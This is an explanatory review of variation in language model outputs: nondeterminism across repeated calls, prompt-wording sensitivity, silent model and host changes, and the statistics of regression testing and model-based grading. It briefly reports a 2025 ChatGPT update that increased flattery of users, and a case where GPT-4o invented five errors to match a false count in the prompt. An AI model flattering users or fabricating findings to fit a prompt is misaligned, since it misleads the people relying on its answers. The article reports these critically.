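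Suzuki works for GFLOPS, a Tokyo company that sells a deterministic system for this kind of document check, and has applied for a patent on it. Nobody outside the company has yet reproduced the system's results. These are good reasons to be cautious about the paper's argument that regulated work needs byte-for-byte repeatability, but weaker reasons to doubt its measurements of other companies' models, which anybody with an account and about $1,300 could repeat.

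### Settings that have gone, and settings that don't help

Operators used to lower the temperature to get steadier answers, but many current models no longer allow it. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* strongly recommended that developers leave the temperature alone, along with top_p and top_k, two settings that restrict the random draw to the more likely tokens. Google began ignoring all three settings with Gemini 3.6 Flash, and its documentation warns that future models will return an error instead. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* gives the same rule for business customers, and Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* tells developers to delete the settings from their code.

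Other companies have made similar changes. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, lists the same three settings as removed from Claude Opus 4.7. By October, according to Suzuki, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and both GPT-6 models rejected any request for temperature zero. The GPT-6 models accepted a seed, but their text still changed on every prompt. This is consistent with the providers' documentation, which Suzuki notes describes seeds as working on a "best effort" basis.

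An ignored temperature setting is worse than a rejected one, which a developer notices at once. If the setting is ignored, old code keeps running as before, and a company can report in good faith that it tested at temperature zero when it didn't. Of the seven models in Suzuki's experiment, only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature zero without reasoning first, and it still changed its label on 4 prompts when used through Anthropic's service.

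Google suggests that developers write a system instruction with explicit rules "to improve determinism". This can help when the variation comes from vague instructions. If the shoe shop adds a rule to its system prompt that worn shoes cannot be returned, the probability of "No" may rise from a quarter to nearly one. But the model still draws each token at random, so the wrong opening is rarer but still possible.

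Suzuki also turned down the models' reasoning in the eight deployments that allowed it, and the labels became less steady in seven of them. One might expect the opposite, since a shorter chain of reasoning leaves fewer tokens at which two runs can diverge. GPT-6 Luna went from 14 changed labels to 42 through OpenAI, and from 18 to 43 through Azure. Some of this increase consists of missing answers, because without reasoning the model hit the length limit on 53 of 1,400 calls. But the two Claude Haiku 5.5 deployments also got worse, from 13 to 24 and from 14 to 20. Perhaps reasoning often leads different runs to the same conclusion by different paths, but Suzuki did not design the experiment to test this.

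Shorter prompts reduced variation most in the smallest models. Suzuki kept only the six passages most relevant to each requirement, which shortened the prompts to about 8,000 characters. Three deployments then returned identical text all day, a fourth varied on one of the 49 prompts, and a fifth varied on five. The other nine still varied in their text on 48 or 49 prompts, but their labels changed on at most 7.

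### Other repeat tests

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Same Prompt, Different Answer*, Rover, Siqueira and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through 4,104 trials, about three-quarters of them at temperature zero. At that setting, models behind commercial services also reproduced their own output exactly far less often than models on the researchers' own machines (22.1% of the time versus 95.6%).

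Suzuki points out that the 22.1% is an average over just two models, the only ones tested on every task. The individual results were far apart. Rover and colleagues asked the models to summarise the abstracts of well-known research papers or to extract facts from them. On extraction, DeepSeek's chat model scored 0.80 for exact repetition, on a scale where 1 means the output never changed. Perplexity's Sonar scored between 0.01 and 0.10. But Sonar searches the web before it answers, so the model may receive different search results, and therefore a different input, when the same question is repeated.

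In most of the comparisons, the local models were also smaller than the commercial ones, and a private machine doesn't batch its user's requests with other people's. The researchers tried to separate these factors by running one open model, Llama 3 8B, both locally and through a cloud company. They concluded that the complexity of commercial infrastructure causes the variation, rather than cloud hosting in itself. Suzuki's test with batch invariance on and off supports this conclusion more directly.

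Rover and colleagues also found that the differing replies were nearly equivalent in meaning, scoring above 0.97 on an automatic measure of similarity. That is reassuring for summaries of abstracts but less so for verdicts, because two long replies can share almost every word and still reach opposite conclusions if only one contains a "not".

Small differences can also grow when a model's output feeds into further steps. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) had six models write programs to analyse twelve years of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. They used two styles of prompt and up to four temperatures, and ran each combination ten times. The question was whether departments that make more appointments also reappoint people at a higher or lower rate. The estimated effect varied in size and even in direction, and some runs at temperature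 zero led to different conclusions. Most of the programs found no statistically significant relationship, as a human analyst had. The differences came mainly from how the programs prepared the data, such as how they sorted the records and treated missing values. The instructions had left these choices open, so part of the variation reflects a vague task.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 60 graduate-level economics problems to 38 models, five times each at temperature zero. The final answer changed about 0.6 to 0.7 times, on average, over the five attempts. The models were right 52.5% of the time, so they were considerably more consistent than accurate. When Akimitsu added an irrelevant passage to the problems, models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat one wrong answer, while reasoning models gave varying answers. The reasoning models would look worse in a test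 of repeatability, but the variation would give a user who asked twice some warning. Akimitsu sent the requests through OpenRouter, which may send successive calls to different hosts, so some of the variation may come from the hosts.

### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

Over months, the service itself may change, beyond its variation from call to call. This became a public issue through a dispute that began in July 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou released *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The March version correctly judged whether a number was prime 97.6% of the time, and the June version 2.4%. The share of generated programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many users had been complaining that GPT-4 was getting worse, and they took the paper as proof.

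Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that the paper had measured behaviour, which readers had mistaken for ability. All the numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. By their analysis, neither version was working the problem out. The March version tended to answer "prime" and the June version "not prime", so the score fell from almost 100% to almost zero. The number of working programs fell for a similar reason. The June version tended to wrap its code in formatting marks for display, and the test ran those marks as part of the code.

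Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers to the test and found a smaller drop in accuracy, from 84% in March to 51% in June. Even with this correction, there seems to have been a real decline. But on an even mix of primes and composites, a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%, so the June result is consistent with what Narayanan and Kapoor had said about that version.

Their distinction between changed behavior and lost ability is sound, but it would not have helped a company whose software ran GPT-4's code directly. Most of that code would have stopped working in June, even though the model could still program. The distinction matters more when choosing a fix, because a few lines of software can strip out formatting marks but can't restore a lost ability.

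### Changes under an unchanged name

Bae, Kil and colleagues (2026) report a similar case in *When the Knowledge Base Becomes the Gold Standard*, which tests how well models translate the *Seungjeongwon Ilgi*, the daily journal of the royal secretariat of Joseon Korea. They accessed one of the models, a version of Gemma 4, through a commercial service under the undated name gemma-4-26b-a4b-it. In their first run, it translated all 300 test documents. When they later ran the same code with the same settings and prompts, the average output fell from 244 characters to 34, and 185 of the 300 outputs were empty.

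The model had begun to reason at length before translating. The reasoning often used up the 2,048 tokens that the researchers had allowed for the whole reply, leaving no room for a translation. The service rejected every setting that might have turned the reasoning off. Raising the limit to 8,192 tokens fixed most of the documents, but 34 still did not finish, and even with 32,768 tokens they were incomplete after 500 seconds.

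A test that scored only the translations would have appeared to show a collapse in the model's knowledge of classical Korean records, but nothing suggests that the model had lost any of that knowledge. As with GPT-4's code, the output had changed form, and a limit on the user's side that had worked before no longer suited it. The change still harmed the research, because Bae and colleagues could no longer reproduce the model's earlier behaviour and left it out when they repeated their experiment on a second set of documents.

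This change was easy to notice because more than half of the outputs were blank. A shift of a few percentage points in the labels would have looked like the ordinary variation in Suzuki's table, and detecting it would have required repeated sampling and statistical analysis.

### One open model on many hosts

Anyone may run a model with public weights, so many companies sell access to the same one. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied this market using records from AI Ping, a Chinese service that measures hosts and routes requests to them. In the last three months of 2025, AI Ping listed 29 hosts, 23 of which offered DeepSeek-V3 or R1. The hosts charged similar prices but differed more in speed, the length of text they accepted, which API features worked, and what happened when a request failed. Some returned the wrong error code or an empty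 error message, which makes it hard to tell whether the operator's software should try again.

These differences can change what a user sees even if the weights are the same. A long conversation that fits on one host may exceed the limit on another. The researchers did not compare the quality of the answers or check whether every host ran the original weights rather than, for example, a version compressed to save memory. They belong to the team behind AI Ping, which benefits if customers believe the choice of host matters.

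The best evidence of the effect on answers again comes from Suzuki, who ran the same Gemma model with the same software and settings on two types of Nvidia processor. On 650 items where the two machines received identical prompts, 30 labels (4.6%) differed. Eleven days later, another machine with the second type of processor exactly reproduced the results of the earlier machine of that type. Two hosting companies could differ in the same way even if both were honest and careful. A customer whose requests alternate between them, perhaps because a routing service is looking for the lowest price, would see variation that looks random even though each host is consistent.

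### What providers promise about names

An operator who uses an alias is exposed to drift, which using a snapshot is supposed to prevent. According to Anthropic's *Models overview* of September 2025, an alias was a short name without a date, and it typically moved to a newer snapshot within a week of that snapshot's release. Anthropic recommended dated names for products in use and aliases for experiments.

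The meaning of a short name has since changed. Since the 4.6 generation, Anthropic has given its models names without dates, such as claude-sonnet-4-6, and each refers to one fixed snapshot. The company has committed not to update the weights or configuration of an existing name, and in its documentation it calls the belief that such names always point to the latest version a common misconception. But claude-sonnet-4-5 has the same form and is an alias, so an operator cannot tell from the form of a name whether the model behind it can change. In Suzuki's test, Azure reported dated versions of the two GPT-6 models, while OpenAI's own service returned only the bare names.

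A fixed snapshot guarantees only that the model won't change. The provider can still change the number of requests in a batch or the type of processor, and either can change a label. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran under a dated name through both of its routes, but its text was far less stable through one than through the other.

Even a snapshot that never changes is eventually withdrawn. Providers retire hosted models on a few months' notice, as Suzuki observes, whereas European rules require manufacturers to keep a medical device's technical documents for at least ten years, or fifteen for an implant. Operators may also prefer to keep an old version. Li and colleagues found that customers kept using older models after newer ones came out, and they suggest that a version that has passed a company's own tests becomes a baseline the company is reluctant to give up.

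Providers handle a model's retirement date differently. If requests to the old name fail, the operator knows at once. According to the release notes that Suzuki cites, Google deprecated Gemini 3.5 Flash on 8 October 2026 and began routing requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so products that depended on the old model kept working. But starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash, Google ignores the temperature setting. An operator who had set the temperature to zero on Gemini 3.5 Flash could therefore have been moved to a different model that ignored that setting, without changing any code.

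## How much does the wording of a prompt matter?

Suzuki sent identical prompts every time, but two customers who want the same thing rarely word it the same way. To measure prompt sensitivity, researchers keep a task and its correct answers fixed, change only the wording or layout of the prompts, and compare the results. Some report the gap in results between the best and worst wording. Others report the standard deviation across wordings, or count the questions whose answers change from right to wrong. A model can look sensitive to wording by one of these measures but not by another.

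### A colon or a space

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, studied layout alone. Their tool, FormatSpread, generates layouts for a prompt by varying the separators, spaces, capital letters and style of numbering. The words stay as they were. The team then defined the spread of a task as

$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i, D) - \min_i m(p_i, D)$$

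where $m(p_i, D)$ is the model's accuracy on the set of questions $D$ with layout $p_i$.

In one task, Llama 2 7B, a small open model, was asked to sort short passages by whether they involved a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion. It scored 4.3% when the prompt had a colon after the words "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% when a space replaced the colon. Random guessing among the four categories would score about 25%, so the colon probably pushed the model towards particular wrong categories.

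Most gaps were much smaller. Across 53 tasks, the median spread between the best and worst of ten random layouts was 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap was 87.6 points, for Llama 2 70B, but that came from a search through 320 layouts, and the spread tends to grow as a researcher tries more layouts. For GPT-3.5, also with 320 layouts, the median was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56.2.

Good layouts were hard to find by making small changes one at a time. The team made chains of three layouts, each one small change from the last. Accuracy rose or fell steadily along a chain about a third of the time, as it would if the order were random. A layout that suited one model did not necessarily suit another. When Llama 2 13B or 70B led the other by at least two points with one layout, a different layout reversed the lead by at least as much about 14% of the time.

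### How a scorer can create sensitivity

Some of this effect may come from how answers are marked. If a test of the shoe shop's chatbot accepts only "30 days", a prompt wording that produces "thirty days" will score zero, although the advice is the same. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, give a similar example from a reading comprehension test, where a common measure of word overlap gives "Fifty years" a score of only 0.5 when the reference answer is "50 years".

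Scorers for multiple-choice tests often compare the probabilities that the model gives to the listed options and count the most likely one as its answer, without using any written reply. One prompt in Hua and colleagues' experiment required a reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this format will begin with "I", so the probabilities of "A" and "B" at that point may have little to do with the option it would go on to choose.

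The team tested seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. Where a rule-based scorer was available, they compared it with a language model that judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference. For Gemma 2 9B on a set of school science questions, rule-based scoring gave accuracies from 25% to 90%, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The judge also made the ranking of the four open models more stable, raising the average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

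Two checks count against the possibility that a lenient judge hid real differences. On a set of maths problems, the rule-based scorer could recognise equivalent expressions, and its scores varied with prompt wording about as little as the judge's did. Human markers also mostly agreed with the judge.

The criticism applies to the 2023 results too, because Sclar and colleagues scored most of their tests by comparing the probabilities of the options. When Hua and colleagues tested the chat version of Llama 2 7B, changing the scorer cut the standard deviation from 14 points to 2. Sclar and colleagues used the versions without chat training, so the correction may not fully apply to their results.

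Average scores stayed steady across templates, but individual answers still changed. Human markers checked 50 questions from each benchmark, and for 73% of them the model was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. For the other 27%, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. Hua and colleagues present the 73% as high agreement. On a set of difficult science questions, agreement was 52%. The average barely moved because gains on some questions offset losses on others, as in Xin and colleagues' test of server load.

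For some operators, even a change in the form of the output is a failure, as it would have been for a company whose software ran GPT-4's code directly.

### Has sensitivity fallen?

Leading commercial models seem much less sensitive to layout than the models of 2023, but typing errors still make them less accurate. The most direct evidence is *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks. It introduced typos and extra spaces, padded the prompts with stray characters such as quotation marks, added irrelevant context such as a persona, and used GPT-4o to paraphrase the questions. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost under the worst change of each type, averaged over the benchmarks.

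| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Padding lowered the small Llama model's score by more than 20 points and the two commercial models' scores by less than two. Typos and spacing changes lowered the scores of all eight models in the experiment by between 6.5 and 9.4 points, so greater size and ability helped little. Paraphrasing lowered GPT-5's score more than any other model's, but GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so the result may not hold at its usual settings. Step-by-step reasoning only slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss across three kinds of word-level change, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

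The team also estimated how much of the variation in correctness comes from the wording. For each model they split the variance into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}$$

Here $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. $V_{\text{item}}$ comes from some questions being harder than others, and $V_{\text{prompt}}$ comes from a model getting the same question right under one wording and wrong under another. $V_{\text{prompt}}$ made up more than 25% of the total for the commercial models and about half for most of the open models.

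Those shares are easy to misread because they can rise even when no more answers depend on the wording. Suppose a model always gets 80 of 100 questions right, always gets 10 wrong, and gets the other 10 right under half of the wordings. The total variance is 0.85 × 0.15, or 0.1275, and the wording contributes 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.025, which is 20%. If a new version learns to answer the 10 questions that the old one always got wrong, the wording's share rises to 53%, although the number of answers that depend on it hasn't changed. Romanou and colleagues also ran each prompt only once, so their estimate counts ordinary variation between calls as an effect of wording. They describe it as an upper bound for that reason.

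*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models newer than Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which date from 2025. The tasks are ones most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture or following a simple rule for rearranging letters. The prompts come in families of four that differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of an image, and each model attempted each prompt six times. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best performer, had a 97.5% chance of answering one prompt correctly four times in a row and a 92.4% chance of doing so for all four prompts in a family.

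Most of that difference is arithmetic, since four unrelated prompts that each pass 97.5% of the time would all pass about 90% of the time. Prompts in the same family behaved almost as if they were unrelated. Among the top 12 models, in between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure, all the failures came from one of the four prompts. An operator who tested one prompt from such a family would have a three-in-four chance of picking one that always worked.

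These prompts differ in more than wording, because changing a detail can change the correct answer. Kelly and colleagues also kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed, so the failure rates are higher than they would be on ordinary questions. About three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. On these prompts, recent versions did better. The score for whole families rose from 49.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 73.7% for Fable 5.2, and from 83.4% for GPT-6 Astra to 92.4% for its successor. Cheaper models scored much lower, with GPT-6 Luna at 25.6%. More reasoning also helped, raising Claude Sonnet 5.5's score from 35.3% at low effort to 67.6% at its highest setting.

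Reviews of earlier work are less optimistic. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models trained to follow instructions still do worse when a valid instruction uses phrasing they did not see in training. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) argues that the problem has changed form. GPT-3 needed carefully chosen examples in its prompt. Later models can manage without them, but their behaviour may depend on the requested output format, the order of the information, or the tools available.

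### Rewording compared with repetition

Two identical requests can get different answers, so a fair test of wording must also repeat a single prompt for comparison. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, made this comparison on two small older models at temperature zero. With GPT-4o mini, the number of distinct texts was 24% of the number of runs when the prompt stayed the same and 57% when it was varied with synonyms or small rephrasings. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 9% and 27%. Texts counted as distinct if they differed at all, even if they meant the same thing.

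Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026), in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, compared meanings instead. They collected 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu from Reddit discussions, including whether a mother can pass the virus to her baby through breastfeeding. They put each question to both models 30 times, then did the same with five reworded versions. A separate model converted each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They scored the lists' similarity on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction and unrelated texts would score about 0.5.

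GPT-5 scored 0.932 for consistency across repeats of the same question and 0.962 across rewordings. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.968 and 0.966. The repeat and rewording scores aren't directly comparable, because the first compares single replies, while the second compares averages of 30 replies, and averaging removes most of the variation between runs. GPT-5's higher score for rewordings therefore doesn't show that it was more consistent when the question changed.

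A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Undoing the team's rescaling turns GPT-5's repeat score of 0.932 into an average similarity $c$ of 0.864. If wording had no effect, the similarity between two averages of 30 replies would be about

$$\frac{c}{c + (1-c)/30} = \frac{0.864}{0.864 + 0.0045} \approx 0.995$$

or 0.997 on the team's scale. The actual figure was 0.962, so rewording did change the content. The same calculation for Gemini gives 0.999, against an actual 0.966. It assumes that replies to the reworded questions vary among themselves about as much as replies to the original.

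The user asked for some of that change, because the reworded prompts included instructions on how to reason, such as comparing possible routes of transmission or updating a prior belief. GPT-5's average reply grew from 1,586 tokens to 2,580. The study supports its conclusion that both chatbots gave broadly the same information each time, but it probably overstates how much rewording alone changes the replies. It did not check whether the answers were correct.

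### Why prompt edits have side effects

Operators also reword prompts, usually to fix a fault. Because every token depends on the whole context, a new sentence can affect replies that its writer never had in mind. Suppose the shoe shop has told its chatbot to quote the relevant clause of the returns policy, and a manager adds "Keep answers short and friendly". Quoting the clause makes a reply longer and more formal, so the chatbot may stop doing it.

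*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) tested such edits on two small open models at temperature zero. The models had three tasks with 30 cases each: extracting data in a strict format called JSON, answering questions from supplied documents with citations, and following instructions about form, such as the number of sentences. Commey compared a basic prompt with several supposed improvements. One added generic rules to the user's message, another used a full "improved" system prompt, and a third gave general guidance that explicitly protected each task's required format. The table shows how many of the 30 cases passed every check.

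| Model and task | Basic prompt | Generic rules | Full system prompt | Format-protecting guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, extraction | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, cited answers | 26 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| Llama 3 8B, extraction | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama 3 8B, cited answers | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3 8B, instructions | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |

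With the generic rules, Qwen's total only fell from 50 of 90 cases to 48, but extraction improved greatly and correct cited answers fell sharply. An operator who tracked only the total would have missed both changes. The full system prompt is harder to judge. It raised the total to 65, but Qwen still lost 10 of its 26 correct cited answers, which makes the prompt a poor choice for a product meant to answer questions from documents.

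The choice of cases can't explain a fall as large as 26 to 9, but a change of three, such as Llama's fall from 19 to 16, could easily be chance. The checks were also rigid. Many of the extraction failures with the basic prompt were replies that wrapped the data in formatting marks or added an explanation, and the checks for the document task covered only citation markers and expected terms, not whether the sources supported the answer. A missing citation still matters if the operator has promised one. The models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the effects may differ in size in current models. Prompt changes can have side effects in far stronger systems too, as Anthropic found when it told Claude Code to be less wordy.

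### Requests that arrive in pieces

In a conversation, the earlier messages and replies are part of the prompt. To test what happens when a user reveals a request bit by bit, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, divided complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to work out how long Jay needs to have 60. The user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and later messages give the rate, the target of 60 and finally the melting.

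A model that answers before it receives the last piece of the problem, the melting, will answer three hours, because 60 divided by 20 is 3. Since 8 snowballs melt each hour, the pile grows by only 12 an hour, and the right answer is five hours. When the last piece arrives, the wrong answer and its working are already in the context, where they can influence every token that follows.

The team simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six tasks that included writing code and database queries. The paper's abstract gives the average drop in performance as 39%. Its introduction gives a fall from 90% to 65%, a relative drop of 28%, so the size of the effect seems to depend on how one averages the results. Performance fell even in conversations with only two turns.

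Splitting an instruction into pieces also changes its wording, which could have caused the drop. To check this, the team also gave the model all the pieces at once, as a bulleted list. If a model succeeds with the list but fails in the conversation, the failure comes from the gradual delivery rather than the new wording.

The study measured a model's aptitude, its performance in its best conversations, separately from its unreliability, the gap between its best and worst ones. Aptitude fell only a little, while unreliability rose sharply. The models could usually still do the task, but their success varied much more from one conversation to the next. They tended to guess missing details, offer a full solution too early, and keep relying on it after new information contradicted it.

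Another language model played the user, so the conversations were not typical human ones. They were easier in some ways, because each one eventually supplied all the necessary information and counted as a success if any of the tested model's attempts was right. People also change their minds and leave things out. But all 15 models are at least a year and a half old, so the drop may be a different size today. Kelly and colleagues tested only single questions, so their results don't show whether it is.

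The experiment suggests that when a long conversation has gone wrong, it may help users to start a new one and put everything into the first message. It also means that a chatbot that passes tests that use complete, well-written questions may still fail customers who explain their problem as they go.

### Sensitivity that users want

A chatbot has to respond to what people write to be useful, so a change in its answer is a problem only when the change in the prompt didn't call for it. "Can I return worn shoes?" and "Are worn shoes returnable?" should lead to the same decision. "Can I return shoes I've only tried on indoors?" may deserve a different one, even though it shares more words with the first question than the second does. A customer who writes in simple English may want a simpler explanation, but the returns policy should stay the same.

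Models can fail by responding too little to a change in the prompt. In 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model had answered a familiar version of the question and missed the detail that made this one different. For instance, it would repeat the textbook solution to a well-known riddle even though the key condition had been changed. A test that rewarded only giving the same answer to similar prompts would count this as a success.

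In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) asked six models to find the language errors in 123 short passages, each with three to seven errors. Some prompts stated the number of errors, but the stated number was sometimes two too high or two too low, so responding to it could help or harm. When the stated number rose by four, from two too low to two too high, the GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors. For the two Gemini models, the increase was about 0.2 or less.

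Stating the true number of errors in the prompt mostly helped the models report the right number, and did little to help them find the errors. Without it, GPT-5.4 reported about seven errors too many per passage, and with it, the count was almost exactly right. But in a follow-up on 83 passages, stating the true number raised the average score for the count by 0.22 and the score for the corrections themselves by only 0.04, both on scales from 0 to 1. The stated number had little effect on the Gemini models, which reported two or three errors too few regardless of the prompt.

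The harm is clearest when the prompt gives the wrong number of errors. One passage contained four errors, and GPT-4o found one of them when the prompt gave no number. When told there were six, it reported that same error and made up five others.

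## Why do ordinary regression tests miss failures and raise false alarms?

A prompt that used to get a right answer can get a wrong one after the provider replaces the model, even if the operator hasn't changed the prompt. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, measured how often this happened between versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models and concluded that developers need a different kind of regression test.

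### Lost answers behind a better average

The models labeled text as toxic or non-toxic, as websites do to moderate discussions. The team used 1,000 online comments, 41 of them toxic, and 174 discussions from the programming site GitHub, 74 of them toxic. They ran five models, released between March 2022 and September 2023, at temperature zero with four different prompts. Treating each pair of models as a possible update gave 80 comparisons. Accuracy fell in 47 of them, and by more than five points in 33.

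The same update could help one prompt and hurt another. OpenAI switched the model behind the name gpt-3.5-turbo from a March 2023 snapshot to a June one. Accuracy on the comments then fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with a short instruction alone, but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% when the prompt also included two examples.

Across all the updates, 10.9% of labels went from right to wrong. Even when an update raised overall accuracy, it almost always made at least one right answer wrong. Ordinary software testing counts any such loss as a fault, so a suite of 200 of these cases would show about 22 new failures after an average update, even if the new model was better overall.

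Ordinary variation between calls may explain some of those changes, but probably not most of them. The team ran each text 20 times at a temperature of 0.7 to measure how consistent the labels were. In 63.8% of the regressions, all 20 runs gave the same label.

Checking only overall accuracy can instead hide a serious loss. The update from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 raised accuracy on the comments by 11.8 points, averaged over the four prompts, and lowered it on the GitHub discussions by 16.8. Ma and colleagues suspect that a new training method is responsible. One simple explanation is that the newer model answered "non-toxic" more often, which is right for 95.9% of the comments but only 57% of the discussions. A program that labelled every comment "non-toxic" would have been more accurate than any model in the study, while missing all 41 toxic comments.

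Ma and colleagues therefore proposed testing slices, groups of related cases on which a model should perform alike. A slice test fails only when the score for the whole group drops by more than a set amount. In the GitHub set, toxic discussions made up 42.5% of the cases but 90% of the regressions. Among the toxic discussions, those in which the toxicity targeted code made up 21.6% of the cases but 33.3% of the regressions. A moderator could act on that difference, but the slice contained only 16 discussions, too few to be confident of it. The team also relied on topic labels from an earlier study. Few operators have such labels, though researchers have developed ways to find slices automatically.

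### Alarms when nothing has changed

Testing individual cases also causes false alarms when nobody has changed anything. Suppose the shoe shop has 200 tests and its chatbot passes each one 98% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it passes all of them in one run is

$$0.98^{200} \approx 0.018$$

or about 2%. If the shop blocks a release whenever a test fails, it will block an unchanged chatbot 98 times out of 100. To pass the whole suite 95% of the time, the chatbot would have to pass each test 99.97% of the time.

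The shop could rerun failed tests, as programmers do with flaky ones. If it allows three attempts and accepts any success, the unchanged chatbot will pass the whole suite 99.8% of the time. But retries hide real faults. If an update cuts the chance of a right answer on one test from 98% to 50%, that test will still pass seven times out of eight.

The shop could instead raise an alarm only when at least nine tests fail. An unchanged chatbot fails four tests on average and reaches nine in only about 2% of runs, so false alarms would be rare. But if an update doubles the failure rate from 2% to 4%, the suite will miss the change about 60% of the time.

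### Small and rare regressions

To detect a small decline, a tester needs far more trials than most suites contain. Suppose a chatbot's rate of right answers falls from 90% to 87%, which means 300 more wrong answers in every 10,000. The usual formula for the number of independent trials per version is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it detects a real fall of this size four times out of five. With 0.90 and 0.87, $n$ is about 1,770. With 200 trials per version, the test would catch the fall only about 15% of the time.

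Halving the difference between the rates roughly quadruples the number of trials needed to detect it. Detecting a fall from 90% to 89% takes about 14,700 trials per version. The trials must also be independent. Asking 177 questions ten times each does not count as 1,770 trials, because a chatbot that gets a question wrong once is likely to get it wrong again. Running both versions on the same questions can reduce the number of trials needed.

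Each slice needs its own sample, so adding slices requires more testing. More slices also create more opportunities for false alarms. If a suite has 20 slices, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, an unchanged chatbot will set off at least one alarm 64% of the time.

Rare failures are even harder to detect. A thousand trials will usually miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, and a tester would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. By the same formula as before, showing that an update had doubled the rate to two in 10,000 would take about 235,000 trials per version.

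A computer can generate that many replies, but someone has to judge them. At one minute each, the 3,540 replies needed to detect the fall from 90% to 87% would take a person 59 hours.

### Deciding which answers are right

A simple rule can judge replies quickly, but it can reject good answers that are worded differently and accept bad ones. If the shoe shop checks only that each reply contains "30 days", it will accept "You have 30 days, even if you've worn them outside". The right answer can also depend on who is asking. Huo and colleagues point out that a product manager and a technical lead may need different replies to the same query.

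Even a perfect rule covers only the qualities someone thought to test. The shop might test whether the chatbot states the returns policy correctly but not whether it has begun to flatter customers. In 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update after its tests failed to catch an increase in flattery.

Many developers now use a language model to grade answers. It can accept different wordings of the same answer and judge qualities such as tone, but its grades vary.

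### Graders that disagree with themselves

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of how much a grader varies between runs. Yorke took 500 difficult coding and maths prompts, each with one stored answer from each of two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini. A fixed snapshot of GPT-4.1 compared the two answers at temperature zero, once in each order, and Yorke averaged the two verdicts into a win, a loss or a tie. The prompts and answers never changed, so any difference between runs came from the grader.

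Three identical runs gave GPT-4.1 mini overall scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100. But on average, 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed between any two runs. From the first run to the second, 56 outcomes moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 moved towards its rival, so most of the changes cancelled out in the total. A regression test that checked each outcome separately would have reported 105 changes, even though the setup was the same.

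Most of these changes were into or out of a tie, and only 2.0% of outcomes switched from one winner to the other. Yorke also chose two models of similar quality, so many of the comparisons were close. When a separate run of the grader had produced an exact tie, the outcome changed 43.4% of the time, compared with about 5% when that run had produced a strong preference. Many comparisons between two versions of one chatbot will probably be close too.

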